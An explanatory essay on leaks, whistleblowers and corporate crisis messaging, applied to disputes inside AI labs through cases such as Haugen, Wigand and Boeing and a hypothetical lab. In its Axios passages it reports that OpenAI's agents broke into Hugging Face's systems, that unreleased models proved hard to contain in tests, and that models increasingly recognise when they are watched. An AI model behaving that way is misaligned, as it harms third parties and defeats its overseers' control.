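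Pozen argues that leaders tolerate leaks because they depend on them. The White House uses anonymous disclosures to explain secret policies, test reactions and send signals abroad without having to answer for them officially. In his example, unnamed officials tell reporters that Yemen's government has consented to American drone strikes. The public learns something reassuring about a programme the United States hasn't acknowledged, and Yemen's leaders can still deny their part in it.

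Authorised leaks, meaning those that an organisation's leaders approve, work only while readers are unsure who approved them. If the government punished every unauthorised leak, few people would risk one, and readers would assume that any anonymous official was speaking for the president. Unauthorised leaks therefore make authorised ones harder to recognise. Pozen thinks most disclosures fall between the two. For example, an official may have her department's permission to talk to a reporter, but not approval for what she tells him.

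Leaders still punish people who go too far, but mostly in private. They shout at suspects, drop them from meetings or move them to obscure jobs. In Pozen's account, senior officials can leak as long as they avoid seriously harming the country or the president's agenda, while junior officials are not supposed to disclose anything. Most of the leakers the government had recently prosecuted were low- or mid-level staff or contractors. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, said, "Someone at my level never leaks". Pozen takes him to have meant that whatever he told reporters was effectively approved.

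Sagar (2013), a political scientist then at Princeton, replied that Pozen underestimates how hard it is to stop leaks. He argued that legal and technological limits have left the government unable to stop them, and that political pressure has made it unwilling. Pozen's best evidence against this is that even punishments that are easy to impose are rare. Disciplining an official needs no trial and exposes no secrets in court, but when Pozen asked the State Department, the Treasury and two other agencies for records of such penalties for media leaks, they found none. Missing records don't prove that nobody was punished, and the agencies may have failed to identify the leakers. Pozen's and Sagar's explanations could both be partly right.

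### How well does this fit a company?

A company has less need than a government to leak its own secrets, because it can publish them whenever it likes. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI told Axios before anyone else that it was slowing the release of its Astra model over possible cybersecurity risks. OpenAI got a prominent story about its own caution without needing to hide that it was the source.

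Anonymity is more useful to a company when its lawyers would forbid an official statement. An executive who can't say publicly that a departing critic was about to lose her job could have an aide suggest it to a reporter. How often this happens is unknown, because both the aide and the reporter have reason to keep quiet.

Companies can also punish leakers more easily. Most American employers can dismiss someone without proving a crime and can search the laptops they issue. AI labs dismissed staff over alleged leaks in 2024 and 2026. Pozen expects leaders to make an occasional example of junior people, so these dismissals could still fit his theory. Checking whether executives who brief reporters without permission keep their jobs would be a better test, but nobody appears to have collected those cases.

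A lab also has fewer factions than a government, so readers might find it easier to guess who talked. But investors, directors, contractors and former staff learn its secrets too, and a reporter could describe any of them as "familiar with the matter." The double standard is probably the part of Pozen's account that applies best to labs, because permission to talk to reporters mostly comes with rank in a company too.

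### The choices a leaker makes

Suppose Larkfield's head of testing decides to go to a reporter before she resigns. She could hand over her memo asking for a delay or only describe it. The memo is hard to deny, and an outside expert can check whether it supports her. But it is also easier to trace, especially if only six people received it, and handing it over is a clearer breach of her contract. She also loses some control, because the reporter may quote the paragraph in which she praises the new filter.

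Pozen points out that senior officials rarely need to hand over documents, because reporters already find their word credible and newsworthy. Junior staff often do need to, even though they have the least protection and documents are the most traceable kind of evidence.

A leaker who gives one newspaper an exclusive gives its reporter a reason to spend weeks on the material, and can bargain over the publication date. But she depends on one newsroom's judgement, and its editor may drop the story. Going to several newspapers protects her against that and brings in more expertise, but more people then know who she is, and each paper has less to gain from a story that its rivals share.

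Naming her would let readers see what job she held and what she stood to lose, but it would also let Larkfield respond by questioning her competence. She is safer if she stays anonymous, but readers then have to trust the reporter's opinion of her.

A leak before a model's release could still change the company's decision, but few people know about the plan at that point, so the company has a short list of suspects. It can also reply truthfully that it hasn't decided anything yet. After the release, the leaker can describe what actually happened and may already have another job, but by then the public has the model.

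### What it costs

An executive who briefs a reporter with the chief executive's approval risks little, because the company's lawyers can check the wording and nobody will dismiss her for it. An unauthorised leaker could be dismissed and, at a company that pays partly in shares that employees receive only if they stay, could also lose any shares not yet received.

Suppose the head of testing is due $1.2 million in such shares. If Larkfield catches her leaking, she loses the shares, goes six months without her $300,000 salary and pays a lawyer $100,000, for a total loss of $1.45 million. Even with a 10% chance of being caught, her expected loss is $145,000, and the disclosure earns her nothing. Rank alone wouldn't protect a leaker, since a vice-president who leaked against the chief executive's wishes could lose far more shares.

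The best evidence on what happens to employees who speak up comes from fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States from 1996 to 2004. They kept only American companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that courts had dismissed or that companies had settled for less than $3 million. After further checks, 216 alleged frauds remained, including Enron and WorldCom. The frauds are called alleged because companies nearly always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing.

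For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who first revealed the problem. In 64 cases it was the company's management or board. The table below shows who it was in the other 152 cases. Its last column gives more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements.

| Who revealed it | Cases | Share | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
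| Short sellers (investors betting on a fall in the share price) | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
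| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Employees revealed more cases than any other group, though only about one in six. Their true share may be higher, because the researchers credited the media whenever an article named no other source, even if an employee had secretly tipped off the reporter. The researchers also credited whoever set events in motion, who wasn't always the famous whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not the executive Sherron Watkins.

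In 14 of the 17 cases (82%) where the employee's name became known, the employee was dismissed, pushed out or given substantially different duties. Most of these outcomes are based on the employee's own account. In another ten cases the employee stayed anonymous. These figures probably understate the risk, because employees who expected the worst consequences would have kept quiet and never entered the sample.

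Exposing a fraud can help a reporter's career even when it ends the source's. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud with 154 others in similar jobs at the same publications. A year later, 18% of the 17 had moved up and none had moved down. Among the others, 10% had moved up and 12% had moved down.

Employees came forward more often when they could be paid for it. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. There were only 17 healthcare cases, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

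Outsiders are likely to depend more on employees in an AI safety dispute than they did in these frauds. Short sellers, analysts, auditors, shareholders, law firms and the SEC together revealed 79 of the 152 cases, but they mostly follow a company's finances, and a lab's accounts wouldn't show whether its executives overruled the testers. An employee who objects to a lawful but risky decision also can't hope for a share of any money recovered.

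### What readers can't see when a source is anonymous

Readers can give extra weight to a source who risked her job only if they know that she did. When a reporter describes both a tester and an executive's aide as "a person familiar with the matter", readers can't tell which of them took that risk.

In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), "a source familiar" describes real concern among researchers. The source adds that a recent incident had started a wider shift in how the labs think about building larger models safely. In that incident, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The source could have been a worried researcher, or someone close to the leadership who wanted the delay to look responsible, at a time when OpenAI was giving Axios news of it directly. Axios doesn't say which, and the source may have agreed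 to talk only if it didn't.

Anonymity also makes it less risky for insiders on either side to mislead the public. A reporter knows who her source is and can refuse to quote people who have misled her before, but reporters have their own reasons to prefer some sources. In The Week's *The ship of state will always leak*, a journalist who covers government secrets admits that the danger to junior sources could, in theory, push him towards people "who feel immune". If reporters who cover AI labs respond the same way, penalties for leaking will change who gets quoted as well as how many people talk.

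### Frances Haugen's planned release

Frances Haugen's case shows what a dissenter can do with documents, time and professional help. She was a product manager at Facebook and had worked on a team dealing with election interference and misinformation. In late 2020 she began talking to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Before she left the company in May 2021, she photographed her computer screen to copy tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion, much of which was open to ordinary employees.

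She released the material in stages. The Journal had exclusive access at first and started its series, *The Facebook Files*, on 13 September 2021 without naming her. One article quoted an internal slide from 2019 about Instagram, which Facebook owns: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Haugen revealed her identity on the television programme *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Later that month a consortium of 17 American news organisations published its own stories, using redacted copies that her lawyers had supplied to Congress. The exclusive gave the Journal months to understand the documents, and the consortium then put many more reporters to work on them.

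The nonprofit Whistleblower Aid represented Haugen and filed complaints with the SEC. A firm run by Bill Burton, a former spokesman for President Obama, handled her publicity. Luminate, which is backed by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, helped with press and government relations in Europe. Haugen told the New York Times that she was living on gains from cryptocurrency and accepted outside money only for travel and similar expenses. Few employees could have gone so long without worrying about a salary.

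Facebook responded with much larger resources. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, accused the Journal of deliberately mischaracterising the company's work. Facebook then published two of the research presentations with notes in the margins. It pointed out that the "one in three" referred to girls who already had body image issues, not to all teenage girls. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls struggling with the problem thought Instagram helped than thought it made things worse.

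That was a fair correction for anyone who had read the figure as a third of all girls, but it did not refute the finding. Readers could follow the argument because both sides were discussing the same slides. If Haugen had only described the research, Facebook could have dismissed her description and kept the slides private.

Facebook also attacked Haugen's credibility and methods. After the Senate hearing, a spokesperson said she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. While the consortium was preparing its stories, Facebook's communications chief complained of an orchestrated campaign and said a curated selection from millions of documents couldn't support fair conclusions.

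He was right that Haugen had chosen what to copy. The documents were strong evidence of what Facebook's researchers had found and recommended. They were weaker evidence for her larger claim that executives put profit ahead of safety, because that claim depends on why executives rejected the recommendations. Still, Facebook could have corrected the picture by releasing more of its research, but it published only a little.

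Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, received far less attention than Haugen. Facebook dismissed her in 2020, and she turned down $64,000 in severance pay because it came with a non-disparagement agreement. In a long farewell memo, she described how governments and politicians abroad used fake accounts to manipulate the public. BuzzFeed News reported on the memo that September, and in 2021 the Guardian published a series based on her evidence.

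Publicists may explain part of the difference, but Haugen also had more documents, and her subject, American teenagers, mattered more to American editors and senators. Her documents also attracted much of the professional help. A dissenter can therefore get professional help with communications if she has something that lawyers, funders and reporters want. But the company can then use that help against her by describing her as part of an organised campaign rather than an individual acting on conscience.

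### Two dozen anonymous sources

Haugen backed her case with documents and eventually gave her name. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios exclusive published on 24 November 2026, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies, but its main claims had no documents or named sources behind them.

According to these sources, both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

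If she reported accurately, the article shows that a fair number of people close to the two labs, and not just one disgruntled employee, were alarmed and willing to tell a reporter so. It doesn't show how common the alarm was. If the two companies had 10,000 staff between them, 25 employees would be 0.25% of the total. Some of the sources didn't work at either company, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. The sources also weren't necessarily independent of one another, since ten people may have heard about the same failed test in the same meeting.

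Some of the claims are easier to check than others. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had already reported Anthropic's account of a stronger model that it used internally and didn't plan to release. That supports the claim that such models existed, but not the alleged reason for holding them back. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trained exploratory versions it never meant to sell. An outside evaluator with access to the models could test whether they were hard to control. Even internal messages might not settle the claim about executives' priorities, because it concerns motives.

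The companies' replies didn't contradict the sources. An OpenAI spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson also mentioned delays in training a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson, as Mills quotes them, addressed how many employees were worried or whether executives had overruled them. Companies often decline to discuss such things whether the story is right or wrong, so their silence is weak evidence.

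The story could have served several of the purposes on Hess's list. Some of the sources may have been blowing the whistle. Others may have hoped to win the internal argument over whether to keep the best models for the companies' own use. The story could even have been a trial balloon for that policy, and "too powerful to release" is a flattering description for a company's investors to read. Nothing in the article suggests that either company authorised the leaks. The complaints about executives make authorisation unlikely for at least some of the sources, but readers can't rule it out for the rest.

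Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) repeated the story the same day under a much more frightening headline. Two days later, The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* presented it as a split between ordinary researchers and executives. Neither article cited new anonymous sources, so they did not confirm what the two dozen people had told Mills.

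Better support came from people who had spoken under their own names. The New Voice of Ukraine also reported that in September the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had said models were getting better at recognising when someone was watching them. The same month Fortune quoted Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This fits the general alarm in Mills's report but is hard to reconcile with the complaint that executives were out of touch, unless Marks meant senior researchers, which a reporter can check with him because he gave his name.

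## Does a company's wording of a crisis change whom people blame?

Raw Story's word "horror" and The New Voice of Ukraine's word "rift" framed the same Axios article differently. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes the usual definition of framing, which the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave in 1993. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ..." in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who behaved badly or what to do about it.

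In the invented Larkfield dispute, the company says its model "met every requirement of our safety policy", which treats the issue as one of compliance and implies that nobody did wrong and nothing needs fixing. The former head of testing says the company "shipped a model it knew was dangerous". This makes the danger the problem and blames the executives, and the word "knew" presents the release as a moral failing. Both sentences could be true, so a fact-checker could approve both and still not know whom to blame.

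### Choosing a reply

*Accounts, Excuses, and Apologies* (1995), by the communication scholar William Benoit, describes five broad responses open to an accused organisation. Larkfield could deny that the model gave anybody usable help. It could evade responsibility, for example by saying that nobody could have foreseen the problem in June. It could try to make the act seem less offensive by arguing that a search engine offers the same help, or by attacking the person who complained. It could promise corrective action, such as a stronger filter. Or it could admit fault and apologise, which Benoit called mortification.

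W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to help companies choose how to respond to a crisis. He started from the finding that people look for someone to blame when something bad and unexpected happens. The more they hold a company responsible for a crisis, the worse they think of it, so Coombs advised companies to accept more responsibility as the public assigns them more.

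He sorted crises into three clusters. In the victim cluster, people hardly blame the company. If a false rumour spread that Larkfield's model had shut down a hospital, Larkfield could deny it. In the accidental cluster, people blame the company a little. If a software fault switched off the filter for a day, Larkfield could play down its responsibility by explaining that nobody intended the fault or could easily have prevented it. In the preventable cluster, people blame the company heavily. If executives had released the model knowing that the filter didn't work, they should apologise and compensate anyone the model had harmed. A company with a record of similar crises has to respond to an accident as if it were misconduct, because the public will see it that way.

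Coombs also warned that a company weakens its whole response if it combines denial with excuses or apologies, according to *Situational crisis communication theory*, an online encyclopaedia article that lists his guidelines. Larkfield can't convincingly say both that nothing went wrong and that it has fixed the problem.

Coombs put technical faults in the accidental cluster, along with "challenges", in which critics accuse a company of operating inappropriately. He put deliberate misconduct in the preventable cluster. Much of a safety dispute is therefore an argument over which cluster it belongs in. If Larkfield can present the resignation as a disagreement among experts, a mild reply will be enough, but the head of testing needs the public to see misconduct. Coombs based his advice on how responsible people believe the company is, so a guilty company that nobody suspects would get the same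 advice as an innocent one.

### How much the reply matters

Ma and Zhan (2016), in *Effects of attributed responsibility and response strategies on organizational reputation*, combined 35 investigations from 24 studies to test the theory. The more responsible people thought an organisation was, the lower they rated its reputation, with a correlation of −0.54 (zero means no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one). Organisations that gave the reply the theory recommends tended to have better reputations, but the correlation was only 0.23. Perceived responsibility could account for about 29% of the variation in reputation and the reply for about 5%, based on the squares of these correlations.

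That comparison probably makes wording look weaker than it is. The same person usually rates both blame and reputation on one questionnaire, and someone who dislikes a company will tend to blame it and rate it badly. The researchers also wrote the description of the crisis that people read before they saw the reply. In a real dispute, the company helps write that description and can influence how much responsibility people assign to it from the start.

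Experiments have produced conflicting results about which reply works best. *Prescribing versus describing* compared all five of Benoit's options in a single case of a harmful product and found that making the event seem less offensive worked better than the other four, including apology. But *Green Signals, Red Flags* (Cinceoglu, Johann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a later review of 110 studies, which found that corrective action worked best and denial worst. Differences in the test materials may explain part of the conflict. The review in *Crisis response strategy manipulation* found that the texts researchers had used to represent the same strategy, such as an apology, differed between studies.

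Cinceoglu and colleagues also ran their own test on Swiss adults with some experience of investing. Participants read that a manager at a fictional investment firm had accused it of fraud over a supposedly green fund. Those who then saw the firm apologise, show sympathy and provide information thought better of it than those who saw a denial, and both groups thought better of it than those who saw no reply. But the choice of reply made no significant difference to how much of an imaginary 10,000 francs they put into the fund.

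A company's answers can also change how much people blame it. In the experiment behind *Narratives as viable crisis response strategies*, a journalist interviewed the spokesperson of a company caught in a scandal. People blamed the company less when the spokesperson answered the questions with plain information or a relevant story, but not when the spokesperson told stories that avoided the subject.

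### Breaking one's own bad news

Stealing thunder means disclosing one's own bad news before someone else does. In *Stealing thunder* (2005), Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen asked people to read about a company in a crisis. Readers found the company more credible and the crisis less severe if the company had revealed the problem itself. In *Weathering the crisis*, Lee found that stealing thunder had no effect on how severe people thought the crisis was. The tactic worked better in that experiment when people didn't notice that the company was trying to persuade them.

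The benefit of stealing thunder is fairly small. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) pooled six experiments with 1,573 undergraduates, most of them Canadian. The students read about Brian, either a politician whose team had accepted money from a banned donor or a doctor who had failed to care properly for a patient.

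In the main experiment, students rated the trustworthiness of Brian, a politician, at 3.76 out of 9 when a committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. The rating rose to 5.63 when he also explained why he was confessing, even though the explanation added nothing about what he had done wrong. But across all six experiments, confessing correlated only weakly with trust (0.13) and credibility (0.09). These pooled figures are better evidence than the main experiment because they include the team's less successful studies.

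Adults outside universities respond similarly, at least to politicians. *Atoning vs. evading when caught transgressing* (Clementson, Zhao and Beatty, 2024) tested several replies to a scandal on 905 American voters. Confessing first and apologising both worked better than stonewalling, changing the subject or saying nothing.

OpenAI did something similar when it told Axios first that it was slowing the release of its Astra model. Readers who trusted the company more for this were being reasonable, since a careless company would be less likely to volunteer such news. But OpenAI also got to describe the risk before anyone else did.

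Most of these experiments compare a confession with exposure by somebody else. But when an executive has a bad test result in a confidential file, nobody may ever find out. The research therefore gives a company a reason to confess when a leak is likely, but much less reason when its secrets are safe.

### Headlines, first accounts and corrections

Speaking first matters more when readers are slow to revise their first impressions. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) studied headlines that misled readers without being plainly false. In one experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian undergraduates read invented articles, such as one reporting that burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over a longer period. Students who saw a headline about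 the rise scored 46% on a quiz about the articles, compared with 58% for students whose headline reflected the main point.

In another experiment, 47 students read about a crime and then rated photographs of the people involved. They rated the victim less favourably when the headline was about the culprit. Headlines on opinion pieces had no effect on memory. The samples were very small, but these students had the whole article to correct the impression the headline gave, while somebody who scrolls past "Fired researcher attacks Larkfield" on a phone sees only the headline.

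Corrections help, but they don't always restore a reader's original view. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that false accounts still had a slight effect after correction (r = −0.05). Corrections worked less well when the false account came from a credible source, had been heard several times or was corrected late. An official statement repeated by dozens of outlets, or a respected researcher's widely shared resignation thread, could meet all three conditions if the relevant documents emerge only years later.

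Research on false claims about science found a larger lasting effect, although the first summary of it, Chan and Albarracin's analysis of 75 studies, reported no reliable average benefit from debunking (*d* = 0.11, where *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations). In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this average mixed two comparisons.

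People who saw a false claim and a correction believed the claim less than people who saw only the claim (*d* = 0.39), but more than people who had seen neither (*d* = 0.34). If the two figures can be added, the claim alone raised belief by roughly 0.73 and the correction removed slightly more than half of that, though the figures may come from different sets of studies. Chan and Albarracin replied that they had never meant their average to show that corrections fail.

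The benefit of a correction may also be brief. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes two experiments that tracked 6,983 people in total. Fact-checks changed their beliefs at once, but the effect largely faded within two weeks unless the researchers sent reminders. A company can repeat its correction for months, while a dissenter may get only one interview.

Companies have trouble correcting false claims about themselves. *Countering Corporate Misinformation* pooled 13 studies with 5,650 participants and found that companies' replies reduced belief in false claims only modestly (*d* = −0.24) and improved attitudes towards the company even less (*d* = 0.19). If a former employee wrongly accuses a lab, the lab's reply is therefore unlikely to undo all the damage.

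### Labels for a dispute with staff

Disputes between companies and their staff give rise to some familiar frames. Each makes a claim that somebody could check, at least in principle.

| Frame | What it asserts | What it leaves out | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel matter | The departure was about one person's work or conduct | Whether the safety complaint was right | Performance reviews from before the complaint |
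| Breach of trust | The person broke a rule or a confidence | What the person disclosed, and whether others do the same without penalty | The text of the rule and the treatment of similar breaches |
| Disgruntled employee | Resentment explains the accusation | Whether the accusation is true | Evidence that doesn't depend on the person's word |
| Difference of opinion | Reasonable people weighed the same facts differently | Who made the decision, and whether everyone had the same facts | The test results each side saw and the policy in force at the time |
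| Retaliation | The company punished someone for raising a concern | Any other reason for the punishment | Who knew of the complaint, when they knew, and how the company treated colleagues in similar cases |
| Whistleblower | An insider revealed serious wrongdoing | Whether the conduct broke a law or policy, and how much the insider saw | The documents and the relevant rule |

Companies mostly use the first four frames and dissenters the last two, but there are exceptions. In 2023 OpenAI's directors accused their own chief executive of a kind of breach of trust when they said he was "not consistently candid". Several frames can also be accurate at once, since a tester can be angry, break the rules by leaking a memo and be right about the model.

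"Personnel matter" is among the hardest descriptions to test, because the company can cite the employee's privacy as a reason to say no more. Readers may then imagine something worse than a poor review. It's unclear whether such hints do more lasting damage than open accusations. One set of experiments, in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, found that implied falsehoods were harder to correct than explicit ones. But *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* found that people relied more on explicit falsehoods, with or without a correction.

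A charge of "retaliation" often depends on timing. Suppose Larkfield had dismissed its head of testing three weeks after she asked for a delay. That would look like retaliation, but less so if her manager had started disciplinary proceedings a month before her memo. Comparing her with a colleague who broke the same rule without raising a safety concern would be a better test than timing. If he kept his job, the company would have to explain why it dismissed her.

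There is some experimental evidence that an insider's accusation carries more weight than an outsider's. In a separate experiment by Cinceoglu and colleagues, 350 Swiss adults read either a neutral post about the green fund or an accusation against the firm behind it, made by a manager at the firm or by independent outside experts. People rated the firm's image at 3.86 on a seven-point scale after an insider's accusation and 4.16 after an outsider's. When the accusation was fraud, they put 14% of their imaginary money into the fund if an insider had made it and 25% if outsiders had. But the manager had seen internal documents, so readers may have been responding, reasonably, to that better access rather than to the idea of a whistleblower.

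### Brown and Williamson's dossier on Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand led research at the American tobacco company Brown and Williamson until it dismissed him in March 1993. He later said that the company had known nicotine was addictive and that its chief executive had lied to Congress about it. *60 Minutes* interviewed him in August 1995. CBS's lawyers feared that Brown and Williamson would sue over his confidentiality agreement, and the network held the interview back until February 1996.

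Around the time Wigand's account became public, Brown and Williamson's representatives gave the Wall Street Journal a 500-page dossier about him. Investigators had searched his past for evidence of dishonesty and misconduct, and the New York publicist John Scanlon helped promote their findings. The dossier was an elaborate attempt to frame Wigand as a disgruntled employee. Even if it had been entirely accurate, it wouldn't have shown what the company knew about nicotine.

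The company had wanted a story about Wigand's character, but the Journal's reporters Suein Hwang and Milo Geyelin checked the dossier before writing about it. Their article, *Getting Personal*, published on 1 February 1996, was about the company's campaign against him. It reported that the evidence for many of the serious allegations was thin or contradictory, and that some were untrue, including a claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting.

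The dossier was unusually easy to check because its specific claims concerned court cases, former employers and other matters that left records. Some of Brown and Williamson's own files on nicotine were also public by then. A paralegal at a law firm working for the company had copied thousands of pages, and the University of California put many of them online in 1995. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 2006 a federal judge ruled that Brown and Williamson and other tobacco companies had deceived the public about the dangers of smoking.

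The attack on Wigand's character failed, but the confidentiality agreement had already helped keep his interview off the air for months. A vaguer attack might have worked better, because reporters would have had little to disprove if a spokesperson had told them only that Wigand had left over "personal issues".

### Boeing's statements after the Lion Air crash

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manual.

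In a statement on 27 November, Boeing responded to the Indonesian investigators' preliminary report by drawing attention to the airline's maintenance work and to a procedure that the pilots on the previous day's flight had used to deal with a similar problem. Boeing pointed out that the report didn't say whether the pilots of Flight 610 had followed that procedure. It also assured passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

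The final Indonesian report, released in October 2019, partly supported Boeing's emphasis. Its nine contributing factors included a badly calibrated sensor, poor maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. But they also included the design of MCAS, its reliance on one sensor and its absence from the manual. Boeing had highlighted real causes of the crash but passed over those it was responsible for.

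The SEC, which regulates what American companies tell investors, reached a similar conclusion in 2022. It said Boeing had selected facts pointing to pilot error and poor maintenance. According to the SEC, when Boeing vouched for the aircraft's safety, an internal review had already found that MCAS posed a safety issue, and the company had begun to redesign it. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Dennis Muilenburg, its chief executive at the time of the crash, agreed to pay $1 million, both without admitting or denying the findings.

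It is harder to say whether the statement changed whom people blamed. The MAX kept flying for more than four months, until a second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157 people. MCAS had again acted on a faulty sensor reading. But in December 2018 the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had made its own estimate that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and it let the aircraft fly while Boeing changed the software. Passengers who trusted the MAX may therefore have been trusting the FAA rather than Boeing's statement.

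The public also had sources other than Boeing. The Wall Street Journal had reported two weeks before the statement that Boeing had withheld information about the new system, and American pilots' unions had complained publicly. A reader could have known all this and still found pilot error a familiar and plausible explanation.

### When a denial rebounds

After the second crash, Boeing's assurance about the first became part of the case against it. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication*, tested what happens when a company denies misconduct by managers and an official finding then contradicts the denial. People became angrier and thought less of the company. After a guilty finding, companies that had responded with positive action kept a significantly better reputation than those that had denied the charge or said nothing.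 Coombs and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how well denial works because they ended before anyone had established who was responsible.

The risk of a rebound depends on whether someone can show that the denial was false. Reporters could compare Brown and Williamson's claims with court records and the company's own files, and air accident investigators could examine the wreckage and flight data from the MAX. Few disputes inside AI labs get that kind of scrutiny. An executive who expects the test results and internal messages to stay confidential has little reason to fear a rebound, even from a false denial. Dissenters can also face a rebound. If the head of testing says that Larkfield "knew" its model was dangerous and the company then publishes a memo in which she called the risk uncertain, readers may stop believing the rest of her account, including the parts that were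 right.

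## Do people allow for what they have not been told?

Executives who keep bad test results confidential may never face a rebound, but readers could still hold the secrecy against them. Economists have used an argument called unravelling to work out when readers would do this to the right degree.

### Why silence ought to be bad news

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considered a salesman who knows more about his product than his customers do. He can reveal what he knows or keep quiet, but he can't lie. Customers who understand this expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable.

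Suppose everybody knows that Larkfield has run 50 safety trials. The model could have failed 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times, and each number is equally likely. Larkfield can either publish the logs, which it can't forge, or say nothing. It wants readers to think the model failed as few times as possible.

If Larkfield stayed silent whatever the result, readers would expect two failures, the average. But then Larkfield would do better to publish if it had no failures or one. Once readers realise this, they take silence to mean two, three or four failures, which average three, so Larkfield would also gain by publishing if it had two. That leaves three and four, which average 3.5, so it would publish three as well. Four failures is the only result it has no reason to publish, so readers can infer that result from its silence.

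The argument requires readers to know that the evidence exists, know what Larkfield wants them to believe, and follow the reasoning to its end. It does not require the company's managers to be honest, and no law forced the company to publish.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that competition between the parties can make up for readers being less sophisticated. If two sides with opposed interests both hold the evidence, one of them always gains by publishing whatever the other has left out. Larkfield would publish the trials that went well, and its former head of testing would publish those that went badly. Even a gullible reader would then see them all, although one side is a single person with the logs and the other has a whole department.

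### Where the argument breaks down

Readers often don't know whether a party has any evidence to withhold. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, analysed this problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there is only an even chance that Larkfield ran the trials. Imagine ten equally likely cases, five with no trials and one for each result from zero to four failures. Larkfield now publishes if it has two failures or fewer and otherwise stays silent, which leaves seven silent cases. The model would fail twice on average in the five untested cases, and three and four times in the other two. That makes 17 failures over seven cases, so readers who see silence should expect about 2.4 failures. This estimate is too low for a company hiding four failures and slightly too high for one with no results to hide.

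Readers' uncertainty about what they haven't been told helps a gagged employee less than it helps a company. If a former tester says nothing, readers can't tell whether she saw alarming logs or never had access to them. When Larkfield refuses to discuss her departure on privacy grounds, readers can't tell whether her personnel file contains a damning review or nothing of interest.

Readers can better allow for missing evidence if they know what evidence to expect. *Modeling skepticism* (2025), a set of lecture slides, presents a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin in which a manager may have only part of the information. The manager discloses all the good news and suppresses the bad, and investors value the company lower to allow for this. Suppose a lab's AI system would pass 80 of 100 safety tests, and the lab has results for 90 of them, 72 passes and 18 failures. It publishes only the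 passes. The system would pass only eight of the 28 tests with no published result, or 29%. But a reader can make this correction only if she knows that there were 100 tests.

Unravelling also fails when the law stops somebody from speaking. Readers can't infer what a gagged employee knows from her silence. If they haven't heard about the gag, they may think she is content, and some agreements forbid people to reveal that they have signed them. Readers can be equally unfair to Larkfield if they assume the worst when privacy law prevents it from releasing her performance reviews.

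Each party can partly free the other to speak. The head of testing could publicly consent to Larkfield disclosing her file, and Larkfield could release her from the agreement. Continued silence would then be a choice, and readers could reasonably draw some conclusion from it, but only a limited one. The file may contain complaints from colleagues who also have a right to privacy, and she may have left without keeping any documents.

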